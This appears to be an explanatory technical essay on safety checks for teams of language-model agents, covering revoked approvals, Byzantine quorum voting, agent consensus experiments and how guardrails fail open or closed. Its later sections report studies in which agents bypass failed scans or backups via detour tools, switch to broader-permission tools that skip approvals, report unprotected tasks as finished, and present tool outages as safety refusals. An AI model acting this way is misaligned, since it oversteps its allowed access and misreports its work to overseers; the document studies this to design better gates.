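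A withdrawal can take up to five minutes to reach the copy. If the withdrawal comes at a random time between two refreshes, the average delay is two and a half minutes, and a request made three minutes after the withdrawal still has a (5 − 3)/5, or 40%, chance of passing. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) measured the same pattern in software that checked for withdrawals every 5 seconds. The software started refusing requests an average of 2.6 seconds after a withdrawal, and at most 5.2 seconds after.

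A shorter interval helps, but fast agents can still do a lot within it. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026), which also treats permissions as cached copies, calculates that a delay of five time steps allows 500 unauthorised operations if agents carry out 100 per step.

If the check reads the live record at 10:03, it finds the withdrawal and blocks the deployment. This adds a request to each deployment and makes the check depend on the memory store being reachable. The check also has to look up the current status of the approval for this exact version, because a search for "approval of 2.4" might return the old entry, as happened with the revoked policies. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) examined 17 published security advisories in which software went beyond what somebody had approved. In five of them, an approval remained valid after a change to something it depended on, such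 as a script or a configuration entry.

Reading the live record still leaves a short gap between the check and the release. If the check reads the record at 10:03:00 and the new version is released at 10:03:02, a withdrawal in between comes too late to stop the release. PlanFence has the same gap between the owner's last reply and the action. To close the gap, the system has to make the check and the release a single step, or make withdrawals wait until a release in progress has finished.

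The gap between the check and the deployment is much longer if the check happens when the worker submits its request and the request then waits in a queue. A request that passed at 9:58 could take effect at 10:06, even though the check had read the live record. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) warns that messages, reservations and prepared changes already under way can continue after approval is withdrawn. The deployment tool therefore has to read the approval when the request leaves the queue, immediately before version 2.4 goes live.

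## Agreement and voting when some agents are faulty or unreachable

If a web shop has a single checker whose prompt tells it to trust whatever the worker sends, one bad approval is enough to put version 2.4 live. Suppose the company uses seven checkers instead. Each runs its own scan and votes, and the deployment tool releases a version only if enough of them approve it. The company has to decide how many approvals to require, given that some checkers may be faulty and others unreachable during the vote.

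In the theory of such votes, a participant is *honest* if it follows the rules. An honest checker can be wrong about version 2.4, but it votes only once on each version and tells everyone the same thing. A Byzantine checker may vote more than once on a version or tell different participants different things. The *quorum* is the number of votes needed to settle a decision.

### Why seven checkers need five votes

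Let n be the number of checkers and f the largest number of faulty checkers that the vote should tolerate. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) explains how n and f depend on each other.

The vote can't wait for all n checkers, because f of them may be faulty and never answer. It has to work with n − f votes. But the silent checkers may be honest ones with a slow connection, in which case f of the votes that did arrive come from faulty checkers. That leaves n − 2f honest votes, which have to outnumber the faulty ones:

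n − 2f > f, and therefore n > 3f.

The smallest possible number of checkers is n = 3f + 1, and the quorum is n − f = 2f + 1.

Any two quorums together contain 2(2f + 1) = 4f + 2 votes, but there are only 3f + 1 checkers, so at least (4f + 2) − (3f + 1) = f + 1 checkers belong to both. At most f checkers are faulty, so at least one of the shared checkers is honest. An honest checker doesn't vote both ways, so the group can't approve version 2.4 with one quorum and reject it with another.

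With f = 2, the web shop needs seven checkers and a quorum of five. Any two quorums share at least 5 + 5 − 7 = 3 checkers. At most two of these are faulty, so at least one is not. With only six checkers, the vote would have to work with four answers because two checkers might not reply, and two quorums of four might share only the two faulty checkers.

The next table compares other quorums for seven checkers, two of which may be faulty.

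| Votes required | Checkers shared by any two quorums | Honest votes behind every approval | Checkers that can be unreachable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (simple majority) | At least 1 | At least 2 | 3 |
| 5 | At least 3 | At least 3 | 2 |
| 6 | At least 5 | At least 4 | 1 |
| 7 (unanimity) | 7 | 5 | 0 |

A simple majority is the right rule if faulty checkers only crash, because a crashed checker can't vote twice. It can fail under Byzantine faults because the only member two majorities share may be faulty and can tell each majority something different, according to lecture slides from KAUST.

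### A split into four and three

Suppose a partition separates checkers A, B, C and D from E, F and G. With a quorum of five, neither group can decide, so version 2.4 waits until the connection is back. With a simple majority, the group of four can approve the release by itself.

If all seven checkers are honest, the majority rule still gives a consistent result, because the group of three can't reach four votes. But suppose D is faulty and can still reach both groups. It votes "approve" with A, B and C, and "reject" with E, F and G. Each decision now has four votes, and only D voted for both. If the deployment tool receives the first group's decision and the planner receives the second's, the tool releases a version that the planner has recorded as rejected.

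A quorum of five prevents this even if two faulty checkers vote for both sides. The five honest checkers might split three to two, which gives totals of five and four, so only one side can decide. With three faulty checkers, the four honest ones could split evenly, and both sides would reach five. The guarantee therefore fails once more than f checkers are faulty.

The quorum also has to be a share of all seven checkers, not just those that answer. If software dropped silent checkers from the total to keep working after a few lost messages, it would accept three votes out of four on one side of the partition and two out of three on the other. The two sides could then reach opposite decisions even if no agent is faulty.

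### What the vote doesn't guarantee

Castro and Liskov distinguish safety from liveness. For a vote, safety means that the group never reaches contradictory decisions, and liveness means that it eventually reaches one. Neither property guarantees that the decision is correct. If all seven checkers use a scanner that skips the payment page, they may unanimously approve version 2.4 even if that page is broken.

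The derivation treats f as a known limit on the number of faulty checkers, which is reasonable only if the checkers fail independently. Castro and Liskov recommend running different implementations and operating systems, with different passwords and administrators. Seven checkers with the same language model and the same prompt have almost none of this diversity. A misleading code comment that fools one of them may well fool all seven. Using different models should help, but only to the extent that the models make different mistakes.

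An honest checker that restarts without its earlier context may scan version 2.4 again, reach a different conclusion and vote a second time. This has the same effect as a double vote by a Byzantine checker, so ordinary software should store each vote and refuse a second one from the same checker on the same version.

Counting votes is another job for ordinary software, because a faulty planner that collects the votes and reports the total can invent an approval. Lecture slides from the University of Utah describe the usual remedy, a *quorum certificate*, which is a collection of 2f + 1 signed, identical messages. With f = 2, the deployment tool would require five signed approvals of version 2.4 and check the signatures itself.

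Castro and Liskov's algorithm keeps several copies of a service in the same state by making them carry out requests in the same order. One copy, the primary, proposes a place in the order for each request, and the other copies tell one another which proposal they received. With seven copies, up to two of which may be faulty, a copy announces that it is ready once it has five matching messages, counting the proposal. It carries out the request after five such announcements. A faulty primary therefore can't get honest copies to accept different orders. The requester accepts the result after three identical replies, because at least one comes from an honest copy.

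The algorithm requires every copy to produce the same result from the same request in the same state, which language model agents don't do reliably. A developer can still use it to store and order the votes, as long as the agents only supply the votes. Variation between agents will still block some decisions. If seven honest checkers split four to three, neither side has a quorum, and the release has to wait even though no checker is faulty.

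### Votes that may never finish

A famous theorem limits what any voting procedure can promise. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985), proved that no protocol can guarantee a decision under the following conditions, even if only one participant might stop working:

- There is no limit on how long a message or a computation can take.
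- The participants have no synchronised clocks, so they can't use time limits.
- Nobody can tell a dead participant from a very slow one.
- Each participant is deterministic, meaning that the same state and the same message always lead to the same next step.

The result, usually called FLP after its authors' initials, is surprising because the other conditions favor agreement. The network delivers every message correctly and exactly once, though perhaps late and out of order, and no participant sends false information. The protocol only has to choose between two values without ever producing contradictory decisions, and both values must be possible outcomes.

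To prove the theorem, Fischer and colleagues assume that some protocol always reaches a decision and derive a contradiction. They consider a series of starting points in which the seven checkers' opinions change one at a time from all "reject" to all "approve". If each starting point led to a fixed outcome, the outcome would flip between two neighbouring starting points, which differ in only one checker's opinion. If that checker crashes immediately, the other six have the same information in both cases and must decide the same way. At least one of the two starting points can therefore end in either decision.

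Fischer and colleagues then show that the outcome can stay open forever. The network can always deliver the message that has waited longest at a moment that leaves both decisions possible. Repeating this step produces an endless run in which every message arrives but no checker decides. This can happen even if no checker crashes, because the protocol must allow for the possibility that one will.

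The theorem proves that a vote can go on forever, but not that this is likely. Fischer and colleagues suggest avoiding this problem by making realistic assumptions about timing or by requiring a decision only with probability 1. Castro and Liskov take the first approach. Their algorithm never produces contradictory decisions, however slow the network is, but it guarantees an answer only if delays don't keep growing indefinitely.

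When a checker's time limit expires, it is safer for it to record "no approval yet" than "rejected". Five approvals may still be on their way to the deployment tool, and if they arrive, the tool will have an approval where the checker has a rejection.

### Choosing any number between 0 and 50

Language model agents often fail to agree even under easy conditions, which none of these theorems explains. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave groups of agents a game with no right answer. Each agent starts with a random number between 0 and 50. In every round, it sends the whole group a proposal with a short justification, reads the other proposals and then votes to stop or continue. The game ends when at least two thirds of all agents vote to stop. If that hasn't happened after 50 rounds, the game ends without a result.

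The agents reach *valid consensus* if all the honest agents hold the same number when the game stops and at least one honest agent started with that number. No agent gains anything from a particular number, so none has a reason to insist on its own.

Berdoz and colleagues ran the game 600 times with groups of 4, 8 and 16 agents, none of them faulty. 41.6% of the runs ended in valid consensus, and most of the others ran out of time. The success rate fell from 46.6% in groups of 4 to 33.3% in groups of 16. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of runs and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%.

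The wording of the prompt also mattered. With no malicious agents present, Qwen3-14B agents reached valid consensus in 75.4% of runs when the prompt didn't mention malicious agents, and in 59.1% when it said there might be some. A warning that makes agents more suspicious of bad approvals may also make them slower to approve anything.

The researchers then added one to four Byzantine agents to eight honest ones and ran each setting 25 times. Even one Byzantine agent made success much less likely. Most failures were losses of liveness, in which the group did not finish. The groups rarely settled on a bad number.

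Part of that damage follows from the stopping rule. With four Byzantine agents, the group has twelve members and needs eight votes to stop. The prompt told the Byzantine agents that voting to continue was usually best, and if all four do so, all eight honest agents must vote to stop in the same round. Four Byzantine agents out of twelve also exceeds the classical limit, which requires at least thirteen participants in total to tolerate four faulty ones. Groups with eight honest agents and one, two or three Byzantine agents are within that limit.

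Without faulty agents, the game is trivial for an ordinary program. Every agent sees the same proposals, so a fixed rule such as "take the lowest starting number" would produce agreement after one exchange. The Byzantine agents were weaker than the theory allows because they had to send the same message to everyone, so a fixed rule would still give all the honest agents the same number, although a Byzantine agent might have supplied it. The agents had no such rule and had to negotiate. They were prompted to look at what most agents were proposing, which doesn't help much when everybody starts with a different number.

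Berdoz and colleagues tested only two small models from one family. Stronger models would probably agree more often, but even a much higher success rate would not guarantee agreement. If a release requires agreement, the program around the agents should contain the rule for reaching it.

### Six faulty agents out of seven

Other research seems to show that language model agents can far exceed the one-third limit. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports correct group decisions with six Byzantine agents out of seven, whereas the quorum rule allows for only two.

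The agents answered questions with known answers, such as school maths problems. In the proposed method, CP-WBFT, each agent has a confidence score and adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour's score is higher than its own. The group then picks the answer with the highest average confidence. In the most successful version, the score comes from a small classifier trained to predict from the model's internal activity whether an answer is correct.

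With this version, one agent in seven was right at the start, and the group decision was right on all ten questions. When all the agents could talk to each other, every agent reached the correct answer. In a star-shaped network with a faulty agent at the centre, only 28.57% of the agents reached it, although the group decision was still correct.

The faulty agents were much less dangerous than Byzantine ones. They were weaker models, such as GPT-3.5-turbo agents grouped with one GPT-4o-mini agent, and the researchers chose ten questions that strong models tended to get right and weak ones didn't. Even so, 63% to 71% of the agents' first answers to the maths problems in a preliminary experiment were correct. One good agent can account for only 14 of those percentage points, so the supposedly malicious agents must have been right more than half the time.

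The faulty agents also couldn't lie about their confidence, because the classifier estimated it for them. In separate tests, the classifier was 84% to 95% accurate at predicting whether an answer was correct, so it gave a fairly reliable check on every agent. When Zheng and colleagues asked the agents to state their own confidence instead, the group was right on only 20% to 40% of the questions in XSTest, which tests whether models refuse harmless requests.

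### Agents that lie about their confidence

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested confidence weighting against adversarial agents that repeated stored answers from a weak model and always claimed a confidence of 1.0.

They compared CP-WBFT with their own method, Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), in which no agent relies on another agent's claims about itself:

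1. Each agent answers the question, scores its own answer and sends the answer to its neighbours.
2. It uses its own language model to score every answer it receives.
3. Among the answers that score lower than its own, it discards the worst, up to a fixed number F.
4. It revises its answer with the help of those that remain, and the process repeats.

The experiments used seven agents, six rounds and F = 3. Most tests had four strong agents, two weak but honest agents and one adversarial agent. The HMMT-25 test had four strong agents and three adversarial ones. The table shows the results when every agent could communicate with every other.

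| Test | Strong model | Strong agents correct at the start | Honest majority correct at the end, CP-WBFT | Honest majority correct at the end, SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 problems from MATH | GPT-4o-mini | 81% | 49.0% | 78.0% |
| 30 commonsense questions | GPT-5 | 83–85% | 16.7% | 83.3% |
| AIME 2025, a maths competition | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 74–78% | 0.0% | 76.7% |
| HMMT-25, a maths competition | GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 10.0% | 93.3% |

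One adversarial agent was enough to make CP-WBFT give the wrong answer to every AIME question. In the HMMT test, GPT-5.6 Sol started with the correct answer to every question but abandoned most of them after receiving messages from three adversarial agents. Using capable models evidently doesn't protect a group whose rules give the most weight to the agents that claim the most certainty.

With SAC, the honest majority did about as well as the strong agents had done before the discussion, and slightly worse on the HMMT test, so a strong agent that ignored all messages would have done just as well. SAC mainly helped the weak agents, whose accuracy on the MATH problems rose from 26% to 34%.

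Discarding messages can cut off parts of a network, so SAC also needs enough connections between agents. Lee and colleagues require the network to be (F + 1)-robust, which means that for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with F + 1 or more neighbours outside it. Each agent can then ignore F neighbours, and at least one agent's information can still reach everyone. This condition guarantees only that the network stays connected enough. Discarding the wrong answers and keeping the correct ones depends on how well agents judge them, and an overconfident agent may discard a correct answer. The tests covered only one kind of lie and groups of seven or nine agents.

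### Why these results don't break the one-third limit

SAC also did well on the HMMT test, where three of the seven agents were adversarial, more than the classical limit allows. This doesn't contradict the theory, because the limit applies to guaranteeing agreement, while the test measured whether answers were correct.

Suppose someone asks the seven checkers for the sum of 17 and 25. Each honest checker can work out 42 by itself, however many liars there are, so the honest checkers agree without exchanging messages. When a question has a known answer, agents can check what others tell them. The quorum rule covers decisions they can't check this way, such as whether version 2.4 or 2.5 should go live first. Either order may be fine, but everyone has to follow the same one, and a checker can't deduce which order the others have chosen.

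The standard of success also differs. Zheng and colleagues and Lee and colleagues measured how often agents were right against particular adversaries, whereas Castro and Liskov's guarantee must hold for every message that f faulty participants could send, even at the worst possible moment. A score of 100% on ten questions shows that a method worked against the faults tested, but it doesn't establish such a guarantee, which a single possible sequence of messages that causes contradictory decisions would refute.

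The game by Berdoz and colleagues is closer to the classical problem, because the agents could agree on any starting number and had no way to calculate which one to choose. That may be why they found it so hard to agree, even though the task required no knowledge.

The one-third limit applies to networks where message delays have no known maximum. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) assumes a known maximum delay and signed messages, and requires only that more than half of the agents in each role are honest. In its system, DecentLLMs, worker agents write answers and evaluator agents score them. The system combines the scores with a geometric median, a kind of average that a minority of extreme scores can't shift very far. With eight honest evaluators, it chose an honest worker's answer until the number of dishonest evaluators reached seven.

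Jo and Park also describe how an honest vote can approve a poor answer. Suppose seven agents vote for a leader's proposal whenever it is at least as good as their own. A leader with the fourth-best answer wins a majority with its own vote and those of the three agents ranked below it, even though three agents have better answers. On 100 exam questions, DecentLLMs chose 71 correct answers, compared with 64 for a two-thirds vote and 50 for a simple majority. The two voting results came from simulations in which the leader always had roughly the worst answer that could still pass, so the gap would usually be smaller.

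A vote on safety should therefore ask each checker whether version 2.4 meets a fixed standard, not whether it is better than an alternative. The evaluators' scores were not very reliable either. In one example from Jo and Park, a wrong answer scored 83.0 and a correct one 55.6.

### When each agent has only part of the information

So far, every checker could examine all of version 2.4. If each one scans a different part of the code, the checkers have to combine their findings before anyone can judge the release. *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can do this by dividing the data for 30 computing tasks among 2 to 100 agents, which could send direct messages, broadcast to everyone or share files. All the agents then had to submit the answer for the complete data.

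Across 1,620 experiments, the average success rate was 36.9% with DeepSeek-V3.1, 16.9% with GPT-OSS-120B and 8.2% with Qwen3-Next-80B. The table shows DeepSeek's success rate in percent.

| Type of task | 2 agents | 10 agents | 50 agents | 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combining one result from each agent, such as finding the largest number | 85.0 | 68.7 | 38.1 | 40.6 |
| Passing results between neighbours, such as a running total | 61.7 | 28.3 | 17.4 | 14.3 |
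| Rearranging all the data, such as sorting a list | 36.2 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The agents often organised themselves sensibly. When looking for the largest number, they sent nearly all their messages to one agent, which is the most efficient arrangement. But doing the same in the hardest tasks hurt their performance, because the central agent received more data than it could handle.

Some of the decline comes from the growing amount of data, which also made the tasks harder for a single agent that could see all of it. On the hardest tasks, GPT-OSS-120B working alone solved 80.0% with the data for two agents and 26.7% with the data for fifty, while teams of two solved 41.0% and teams of fifty solved none. The exact loss is uncertain because the team results in this comparison are higher than those in the paper's main table.

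Liu and colleagues conclude that agents gather enough information but fail to combine it. Their classification of failures only partly supports this. In 37.2% of the classified runs, an agent submitted an answer too early, in one case after contacting only 28 of 100 agents. In 29.9%, the agents submitted different answers, and in 28.6%, the log shows that an agent received all the data and still calculated wrongly. A run could have more than one of these problems. The wrong calculations are direct evidence of a failure to combine information, but the most common problem was that agents didn't notice how much information they were missing.

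Voting wouldn't necessarily have helped. In one run, 100 agents had to calculate a checksum, a number that summarises the complete data. They submitted 12 different answers, but 86 of the agents agreed on 146. A two-thirds vote would have accepted 146 whether or not it was correct.

In the web shop, voting would be the wrong rule if each of the seven checkers scanned a different part of the code. Six checkers could correctly approve their own parts while the seventh found a hole in the payment page, and the deployment tool would still release version 2.4 because a quorum of five had approved. The tool would have to require an approval for every part. One faulty or unreachable checker could then block every release, so the company would need several checkers for each part and a quorum within each group.

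## Safety checks when the checking service is down

When the scanning service is down, the web shop should keep version 2.3 live until somebody can scan version 2.4. But the worker's task is to release 2.4, and it may have a second deployment tool that doesn't require a scan. If it uses that tool, customers get an unscanned version and the worker reports that it has finished.

In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) made backups, scans and access checks fail, then measured how often agents went ahead anyway.

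### Twelve tasks that require a check

The study used 12 task templates, four for each of three kinds of task. Before an agent changed or deleted a file, a separate copy of the original had to exist. Before it uploaded a file, it needed a scan of the contents and a valid authorisation. Before it queried a database, it had to validate its access.

The agents used Skills, which are reusable written instructions for a type of task, sometimes with scripts attached. In the main experiment, no software enforced the requirements, so an agent that ignored them could still use the tools.

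Seven models did every task three times in each of three conditions. Of the 756 runs, 747 ended normally. In the healthy condition, every service worked. In the other two, the researchers injected either random faults or faults targeted at the service that provided the protection. A targeted service returned an error or an uncertain status without doing its job. The backup or scan really was missing, unlike a payment that goes through but whose confirmation gets lost.

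Ma and colleagues judged each run by the contents of the files, the uploads that arrived and the queries the database ran, not by the agent's report. An agent didn't have to use the prescribed tool. For example, an ordinary copy of a file counted the same as one from the backup service if the agent made it before changing the original.

### Many runs were unprotected from the start

Even with every service working, agents acted without the required protection in 84 of 251 runs.

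| Condition | Runs | Unprotected for any reason | Protection lost after a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 251 | 33.5% | – |
| Random faults | 247 | 37.2% | 9 (3.6%) |
| Targeted faults | 249 | 49.4% | 41 (16.5%) |

The outage explains only about a third of the 49.4% of targeted-fault runs that were unprotected. Even without the losses that followed a fault, 32.9% of the targeted-fault runs and 33.6% of the random-fault runs were unprotected, almost the same as in the healthy condition. A more reliable scanner would still leave the other two thirds of those targeted-fault runs unprotected.

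The 16.5% may also understate the effect of an outage on agents, because an agent that never calls the scanner can't notice that it is down. About 82 of the targeted runs were unprotected for other reasons. If the agents in those runs never relied on the check, the outage could do damage only in the remaining 167, and it did so in 41 of them, about one in four.

Ma and colleagues point out that the two conditions also differed in how often agents encountered a fault. The gap between 9 and 41 losses therefore doesn't show that agents handle random faults better.

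Agents often skip required steps in other tests too. In *MANTRA* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents follow written rules, 76% of the failed checks involved a required tool call that the agent never made. Only 2% involved calls in the wrong order.

Of the 50 runs that lost protection after a fault, 39 still completed the task, so a test of the final state would count them as successes. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes the same problem in the τ² benchmark, where an airline agent cancelled a booking without taking the required second look at the reservation, an omission the benchmark doesn't measure.

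### Large differences between models

Compared with the healthy condition, targeted faults raised the share of unprotected runs by 58.3 percentage points for Qwen Plus, 27.8 for GPT-4o mini and 22.2 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. These three models account for nearly all of the overall increase.

The other four models showed no clear increase, but that doesn't mean they are safe. GPT-4.1 mini never lost protection after a fault because it usually acted without protection from the outset, as it did in 25 of its 36 targeted runs. It completed no task with the protection intact. DeepSeek Flash kept the protection in all 36 runs, yet the two models would tie for first in a ranking by protection lost after a fault.

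The type of task also mattered. After targeted faults, agents lost protection in 18 of 81 database runs, 15 of 84 upload runs and 8 of 84 file runs. Each template had only about 21 runs per condition, so the differences between individual templates are uncertain.

An independent test found similarly large differences between models. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 544 simulated tasks. For each task, the agent could choose between three tools with narrow permissions and three with broader ones. Every tool could do the job, but calls to the narrow ones failed with temporary errors. Qwen3-8B used a broader tool before trying all three narrow ones in 64.9% of tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 each did so in less than 10%.

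In 116 of the tasks, using a broader tool would bypass a validation or an approval, much like the detour in the web shop. Qwen3-8B used a broader tool in 87.1% of these tasks, GPT-5.2 in 5.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 0.9%.

Even the careful models switched to broader tools when narrow ones failed. GPT-5.2 started with a broader tool in only 5 of the 544 tasks, but in 13 tasks it switched to one after trying one narrow tool, and in 35 it switched after trying two. This standard is strict, since a person might also give up on the narrow tools after two had failed. The test measures which tool an agent picks, not whether a required protection was missing when the action took effect.

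### Clearer messages didn't reliably help

An agent might carry on because it doesn't understand that the check has failed. Ma and colleagues tested this in a follow-up of 1,296 runs with four of the models: GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen Plus. They varied how many calls failed, how the failure was worded, and whether the agent could get signed evidence about the state of the protection.

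The wording made little difference overall. Agents lost protection in 43 of 143 runs when the status was an explicit failure, in 44 of 143 when it was "incomplete" and in 48 of 142 when it was "unknown". No wording was consistently best across the models. Woo and colleagues had found that changing where an error message appears has large effects, but Ma and colleagues changed only the message's content.

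A longer outage did more harm with some models. DeepSeek V4 Pro lost protection in 7 of 36 runs when one call failed, in 16 when two failed and in 20 when three failed. Qwen Plus lost protection in 13, 10 and 11 runs, respectively. With three failing calls, the fault occurred in only 11 of Qwen Plus's runs, and it lost protection in all of them, which is 31% of all runs but 100% of those with the fault. All 11 losses came after the first failure, so the later failures made no difference.

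The signed evidence came from the software that hosted the tools, and agents could verify the signature. With an "unknown" status, the evidence reduced the number of runs in which DeepSeek Flash lost protection from 6 of 36 to none. Those six losses show that DeepSeek Flash's perfect record in the main experiment didn't hold under other conditions. The evidence didn't help GPT-4o mini, which lost protection in 12 of 36 runs without it and 13 of 34 with it. In 68 runs, agents received authentic confirmation that the protection was missing and still planned the unprotected action.

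The logs show that every loss of protection in the follow-up came after the model had received the failure message and written a new response. This rules out another possible explanation, that the agent requests the scan and the upload together and the upload is already under way when the scan fails. Agents completed the task in 284 of the 314 runs that lost protection.

General instructions have a similar weakness. When Yang and colleagues told agents to prefer tools with narrow permissions and to retry before switching, the agents used broader tools less, but the benefit shrank once the narrow tools started failing. Training Qwen2.5-7B to refuse harmful requests raised its refusal rate from 21.6% to 85.8%, but its unnecessary use of broader tools also rose, from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed at this specific behavior reduced Qwen3-8B's rate from 64.9% to 27.0%, which is still too high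 for a safety check.

### Requirements that the agent can't drop

ARGUS, the framework that Ma and colleagues built in response, keeps the safety requirements in ordinary software outside the agent. Even when the agent changes its plan, it can't change the conditions that an action has to meet, which the researchers call *obligations*.

A developer writes a contract P that specifies the obligations for each kind of action. When an agent proposes an action a in a state s, ARGUS looks up the set O(P, a, s). It then compares this set with the evidence E collected so far and works out which obligations are still outstanding:

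U = {o ∈ O(P, a, s) : E does not validly support o in state s}.

The action can go ahead only if U is empty. The obligations depend on what the action does, not on which tool does it, so switching to a second deployment tool doesn't remove any of them.

ARGUS ties each piece of evidence to the exact thing it covers. For an upload, the evidence applies only to a particular user, file, destination and *digest*, a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents. If one character of the file changes, the digest changes and the old scan no longer counts. A call to the scanner doesn't count as evidence, because the call may have failed.

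In the web shop, a release during an outage would go as follows:

1. The worker asks to deploy version 2.4. The obligations are a clean scan and an approval, both for this exact code.
2. A valid approval exists, but the scanner has returned an error. U therefore contains only the scan. ARGUS blocks the deployment, keeps the approval and tells the worker what is missing.
3. The worker proposes a new plan: run a second scanner, then deploy.
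4. ARGUS tries the plan on a copy of the files and the evidence. It checks the obligations before every step, and the plan passes. The trial doesn't touch the live shop, and its simulated scan doesn't count as real evidence.
5. ARGUS gives the worker a plan identifier that works only once and only while the state remains the same.
6. The worker submits the identifier. ARGUS compares the current state with the recorded one, repeats the trial and then runs the steps for real, with another check immediately before each one takes effect.

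If somebody edits the code after the second scan, the last check finds a digest that doesn't match, and version 2.4 stays offline.

The trial run catches mistakes that a list of completed steps would miss. For example, an agent may have to back up a configuration file before editing it. "Copy, then edit" and "edit, then copy" contain the same two steps, and both produce a file that looks like a backup, but only the first preserves the original. A successful trial guarantees that the plan respects the obligations, but not that it will complete the user's task.

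ARGUS tests each database query against an empty copy with only the permitted structure. When the query runs for real, the agent gets a view that contains only the permitted rows and columns, so ARGUS doesn't have to filter out private data afterwards.

### Blocking with and without guidance

In 864 runs with the same four models, Ma and colleagues compared three configurations: no enforcement, a gate that blocked unprotected actions with a generic message, and the same gate with guidance on how to proceed safely. In half of the runs, the first three calls to the protection service failed. All the agents had the same tools, including some that could provide equivalent protection.

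All 97 losses of protection occurred without enforcement, and none occurred in the 576 runs scheduled with a gate. The researchers acknowledge that a correct gate should produce zero losses by design, so the result confirms that the gate worked on these tasks but doesn't show that it would cover every route in a real system.

Models completed more tasks during outages when blocking came with guidance. GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 tasks with blocking alone and 21 of 33 with guidance. DeepSeek Flash went from 28 of 36 to 35 of 35, an estimated gain of 22.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 36.1). The estimated gain for GPT-4o mini was 30.6 points, but it is less certain because the interval reached zero. Qwen Plus gained less.

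Without enforcement, DeepSeek V4 Pro completed all 36 tasks during outages but kept the protection in only 19. With blocking alone, it completed nearly all of them safely, so it hardly needed guidance. The model could evidently find a safe route, but often didn't look for one when it could act without it.

Guidance helps only if there is a safe way to finish the task. The tests always provided one, and the protection service worked again after three failed calls. In a real outage, there may be no second scanner, and then it is right to leave the task unfinished. Ma and colleagues therefore count stopping as correct when no safe option remains.

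The experiment also provides little evidence about the value of trying plans on a copy, because ARGUS accepted only 23 such plans, and agents carried out 21 of them. Most of the benefit must have come from the gate and the guidance, which are the simplest parts to build.

### Gates that open when they break

ARGUS protects only actions that pass through it. If the worker can also use a command line to copy files straight to the live server, ARGUS can't stop an unscanned release. The guarantee also holds only if the contract tests for the right condition and the state doesn't change between the last check and the action. It doesn't cover changes that must happen on several machines as a single step.

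The original design didn't check whether an authorisation was still in force, which is the problem with outdated approvals described earlier. In a scripted test without a language model, it let through all 112 operations whose authority had become invalid or unverifiable. An improved version that consulted the live record refused all 112. In 16 of these cases it failed closed, meaning that it refused the operation because the authorisation service was unavailable.

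Some safety checks let actions through when the checking service fails. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 40 popular open-source agent systems, including Gemini CLI, Google's programming agent. Gemini CLI has an optional safety check that uses a language model to judge whether a proposed tool call complies with a security policy. If the request to the model fails, or the reply is empty or unreadable, the software returns "allow". Five of the check's six possible outcomes let the call through.

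Two later guards in Gemini CLI would fail closed if a checker reported an error, but no such error reaches them because the check has already turned it into an ordinary approval. A tester who examined only those two guards would wrongly conclude that the system fails closed.

Weng and colleagues found 146 cases, across 30 of the 40 systems, where software accepted a default or passed on a failure as a normal result. To find them, they had a language model describe what each call should guarantee without seeing the code, then compared that description with the code. Not all 146 cases are dangerous. For example, the agent system JARVIS makes no tool call unless the model answers "yes", which is usually harmless. The researchers judged 23 of the cases technically exploitable, but the missing safeguard was part of the attack in only one of those.

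Failing open can also be a documented choice. OpenAI's Guardrails library checks a language model's inputs and outputs. According to its *Quickstart*, if a guardrail can't run, the library by default continues and reports that the guardrail was not triggered, just as it would after a successful check. OpenAI calls this "fail-safe" mode, although many engineers would expect a system with that name to stop. In "fail-secure" mode, the library raises an error instead.

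Cisco's *Fail modes* describes two separate settings in the DefenseClaw software, one for when the checking service can't be reached and one for when it returns an unusable response. Both fail open by default. If a company changes only one setting, the other fault will still make the check fail open, so a test has to inject both faults.

Letting everything through when the checking service is down makes sense for a chat filter that catches rude language, because blocking everything would silence every conversation. It makes much less sense for a tool that deploys software or sends out customer data.

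Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, fails closed in its auto mode, where a second language model called the classifier reviews many actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, if Anthropic's server returns no verdict on an action, Claude Code denies the action. If the server doesn't review the session at all, Claude Code sends the actions to a classifier itself, so they are still checked.

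A gate that fails closed can cause harm by blocking an urgent action. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) proposes giving robots controlled by language models advance permission for a few emergency actions, such as stopping, moving to a marked safe position or calling a person. The robots can still take these actions when the authorisation software is down, but not ordinary ones. The web shop could similarly let its agents return to version 2.3 or take the payment page offline without a new scan.

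Failing closed doesn't help if nobody notices the outage. *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (2026) tested agents with tools that silently returned empty results because of a fault. With a neutral prompt, the agents presented the empty result as a real absence of data in 56.6% of cases. If the web shop's scanner returned an empty list because its database was down, an agent could report that it had found no security holes. The gate should therefore require a report that names version 2.4 and lists the files scanned, as well as an absence of warnings.

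Agents occasionally presented the outage as a safety refusal, in 0.25% of cases with a neutral prompt and 3.95% with a prompt that emphasised safety. An operator who believed this explanation might change the safety rules instead of repairing the service.

### What would change in a team

Ma and colleagues tested a single agent in each run. It chose the tools, saw the error and decided what to do next. It didn't share memory with other agents or pass work to them.

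A deployment tool that requires a scan report for version 2.4 can check the report whichever agent makes the request. But all the agents have to go through the same check, because a single agent with an unchecked tool could deploy without a report.

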